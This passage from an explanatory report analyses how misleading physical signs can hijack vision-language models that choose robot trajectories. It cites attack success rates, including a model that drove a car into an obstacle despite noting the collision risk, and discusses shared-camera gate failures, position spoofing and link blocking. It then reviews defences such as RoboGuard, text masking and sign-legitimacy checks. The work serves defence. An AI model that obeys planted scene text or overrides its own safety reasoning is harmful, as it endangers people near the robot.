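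A list also gives an attacker two more points of entry, the labels on the picture and the program that generates the candidates. If the labels don't match the trajectories in memory, the model can reason correctly and the robot will still take the wrong path. The explanation on the operator's screen would describe the path the model picked from the picture, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. Altering the generator does less harm if a gate checks its output. The sidewalk robot has no separate gate, so an attacker who altered its planner could put any motion on the list.

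### What misleading signs have done

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested a drone that had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one. GPT-4o chose the crowded roof in 73% of images with a misleading sign in view and in none without the sign. They also tested a small robot car with an obstacle directly ahead. GPT-4o commanded the car to drive on in 88% of cases with a sign on the obstacle, 93% with a sign beside it, and 4% without a sign. In one reply, the model wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but chose to move forward because of the sign.

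If the car had to choose from a checked list, a gate that measures the distance to the obstacle would remove "drive on" from its options, whatever was written on the sign. But both rooftops in the drone test are flat and within reach, so a gate that checks only geometry would pass both. The drone would be safe only if the gate could also detect people.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested models with an even shorter list. The model chose an item for a robot arm to pick up and one of three baskets to put it in. Misleading notes on the table produced the attacker's intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. When a note changed the choice, the model's explanation nearly always mentioned the note. Software could therefore flag replies that refer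 to text in the scene, but it would also flag many that refer to genuine signs.

These tests show that a sign can influence a model's choice even when the model must pick from a short list of answers, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed on the harbour vessel or the sidewalk robot. Burbano and colleagues' figures are for a determined attacker, Samarakoon and colleagues used still photographs, and neither group tested a model choosing from a list of checked trajectories. Christensen and colleagues report no test with an attacker. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may respond differently.

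### When the gate and the selector share a camera

In the harbour system, the network that labels the water and the VLM that picks a line use the same image. A misleading sign probably affects only the VLM, because the water network doesn't interpret text. But if something in the image makes an obstacle look like open water, the gate may approve a line that crosses the obstacle, and the VLM may then pick it.

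Suppose a deception fools the gate 5% of the time and the selector 30% of the time. If the two errors are independent, it fools both 1.5% of the time. If the same feature of the image causes both errors, it can fool both up to 5% of the time, and at that rate the selector adds no protection.

A second sensor on the robot doesn't solve this unless the gate uses it. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a simulated drone with a camera and lidar has to land after an alarm. Software estimates depth from the camera image, finds flat surfaces and passes up to five cropped pictures to a model, which ranks them. The lidar only helps compute the chosen surface's position. The camera therefore supplies both the candidate surfaces and the evidence for choosing among them, and Ortiz and colleagues explicitly assume that the sensors are trustworthy.

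After the drone reaches the chosen site, the model checks a close-up picture before the descent. This could catch people who have walked onto the roof, but a sign that misled the model when it chose the site might mislead it again. If the software finds no flat surface, it offers the four quarters of the image instead, so that the drone always has a next step. Nothing has checked those quarters, so when the surface detector fails, the model no longer chooses from pre-checked options.

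The range sensors that Christensen and colleagues suggest for a production system could also limit deception if the gate passes a path only when both the camera and an independent range sensor show it is clear. An attacker would then have to deceive both sensors to cause a collision, but could block a path by deceiving either one. If each sensor wrongly blocks 2% of good paths, the combined gate blocks up to 4% of them. Nobody has reported testing this arrangement against an attacker on a robot whose VLM chooses from a list.

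The gate also depends on an accurate position for the vessel. The software uses satellite navigation to fix the checked lines to the water, so a false position introduced after the check would shift the vessel's actual path. With the camera focal length assumed earlier, a 5-metre error is larger than the gate's sideways margin at any range up to 50 metres. Comparing the position with radar or lidar measurements of the quay could reveal such an error.

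### RoboGuard

The most thoroughly measured defence against malicious instructions is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. It checks the plans of a language model that controls a robot through commands such as "go to this place". It works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone, and describes the commands available to the robot.
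2. During operation, a separate language model receives the rules and the robot's current map of places and objects. It reasons step by step and writes constraints in temporal logic.
3. Software checks the proposed plan against these constraints. If the plan breaks one, the software replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

For example, if the map shows a person in region 3, the constraint might be

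G ¬goto(region 3)

which means that the robot must never go there. The separate model doesn't receive the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't address it directly.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. In simulation, the strongest attack prepared in advance produced harmful plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. An attacker with access to RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 100% to 0% over 35 harmful requests, though with so few requests the true failure rate could still be as high as 8% (at 95% confidence). RoboGuard didn't block any harmless tasks in either setting.

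They also prove that the final plan satisfies the constraints whatever the first model proposes. As with Zhong and colleagues' shield, the proof is only as useful as the constraints. The remaining failures occurred when the separate model missed a constraint or wrote an unsuitable one. In one set of tests, removing that model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of harmful plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

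RoboGuard hasn't been shown to work on a list of trajectories, but it could supply rules for the gate. If the map included a diver's flag, RoboGuard's separate model could mark the surrounding water as forbidden, and ordinary software could remove every trajectory that crosses that water. This would move some of the judgement about what objects mean out of the selector. It would also bring back the shared-camera problem, because RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and anything that keeps the flag off the map also hides it from that model.

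Writing the same rules into the selector's prompt is a much weaker defence. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent that used GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated robot arm. The prompt forbade touching a certain obstacle, but the arm left it undisturbed in only 34.4% of episodes. Adding a route check outside the language model and a rule for choosing which side to grasp an object from raised this to 91.9%. These tests had no attacker. A prompt rule that a model often breaks under ordinary conditions is unlikely to stop someone who is trying to make the model break it.

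### Separating useful signs from misleading ones

A robot can't ignore all signs. The harbour tests included "keep out" signs that the vessel should obey, and a delivery robot may need to read that a path is closed.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on their basket task: a warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene, a second query to check the plan, and software that masks text in the image. All three substantially reduced successful attacks without harming performance on that task. This is direct evidence for a model choosing from a short list, although the list did not contain motions. Samarakoon and colleagues caution that the defences may impair tasks that require reading labels. If a robot's system draws numbers on the camera image, the software would also have to mask the scene text before the numbers are added, or it would erase them too.

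*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to ignore misleading signs but still follow useful ones. The first model call extracts all text and symbols from the image, the second judges whether they are relevant and legitimate given the task, and the third makes the plan. With this defence, the robot or image-editing agent followed misleading signs about 2.5% of the time on average across seven models. Most models still followed more than 95% of the useful ones. In a comparison using GPT-4o to edit images, a filter that removed every embedded instruction blocked all the misleading ones but also all the useful ones.

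Both rates matter because counting only successful attacks would miss a model's failure to follow useful signs. In one set of tests, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading signs, with or without the defence. It followed only 3.7% of the useful signs without the defence and 97% with it.

Most of this evidence comes from image editing and planned household tasks. The closest case to choosing from a list is a single drone example. The undefended model picked a crowded rooftop with a misleading sign, while the defended model picked a safe roof. The three calls also run one after another, so if each took as long as GPT-5 did at its low setting in the harbour test, the vessel would wait about 48 seconds instead of 16.

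UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) mentions two further defences that Burbano and colleagues plan to study: authenticating text instructions, and checking that they are consistent with the robot's mission and safety. Authentication might work for signs in a warehouse, but it would be hard to apply to a diver's flag, which any boat can fly.

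### Measures nobody has tested against attacks on a list

Shuffling the labels before each query would reduce any bias the model already has toward certain numbers, and would also weaken an attack that uses a sign to favour one number. With 15 lines labelled at random, that number would fall on any given line only one time in 15. Shuffling wouldn't help against a sign that favoured a direction, because the model can find the leftmost line whatever its number. The software should keep the number-to-line mapping on the robot and attach an identifier to each list, so that it can reject a reply to an older list.

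Limits on repeated choices would address constant stopping and slow diversion. The software could call a person after three stops in a row, or if the robot has made less than 10 metres of progress in a minute. These limits need to be in software that the selector can't change. An attacker could also use them to waste an operator's time, for example by stopping ten robots to trigger ten calls.

Mixing the model's choice with the planner's scores, as Peng and colleagues do, only partly limits an attacker's influence. With their probability fusion and an answer that is 2.7 seconds old, the VLM has a weight of about 0.437. The planner's top-ranked trajectory is certain to be selected only if its probability exceeds that of the attacker's choice by more than 0.437/0.563, or about 0.78. A planner that spreads its probability over 64 trajectories will rarely give one of them that large a lead.

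Encryption and authentication can prevent forged replies over the network link, but they can't stop an attacker from blocking the connection. The robot therefore needs a fallback that runs entirely on board. The harbour vessel's fallback is station-keeping, though Christensen and colleagues don't report cutting the link to test it. Ortiz and colleagues suggest a small model on the drone or a medium-sized one at a nearby ground station as alternatives to the cloud. A small on-board model could keep choosing trajectories after the link fails, if it chooses well enough to be useful.

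The sidewalk trial gives a rough idea of how a blocked link would affect driving. If that robot fell back on its planner's top choice, it would behave like the version without a VLM, which needed about four times as many takeovers per metre as the best version with one. An attacker could block the link without deceiving any model, and if the operator used the same link, nobody could take over.
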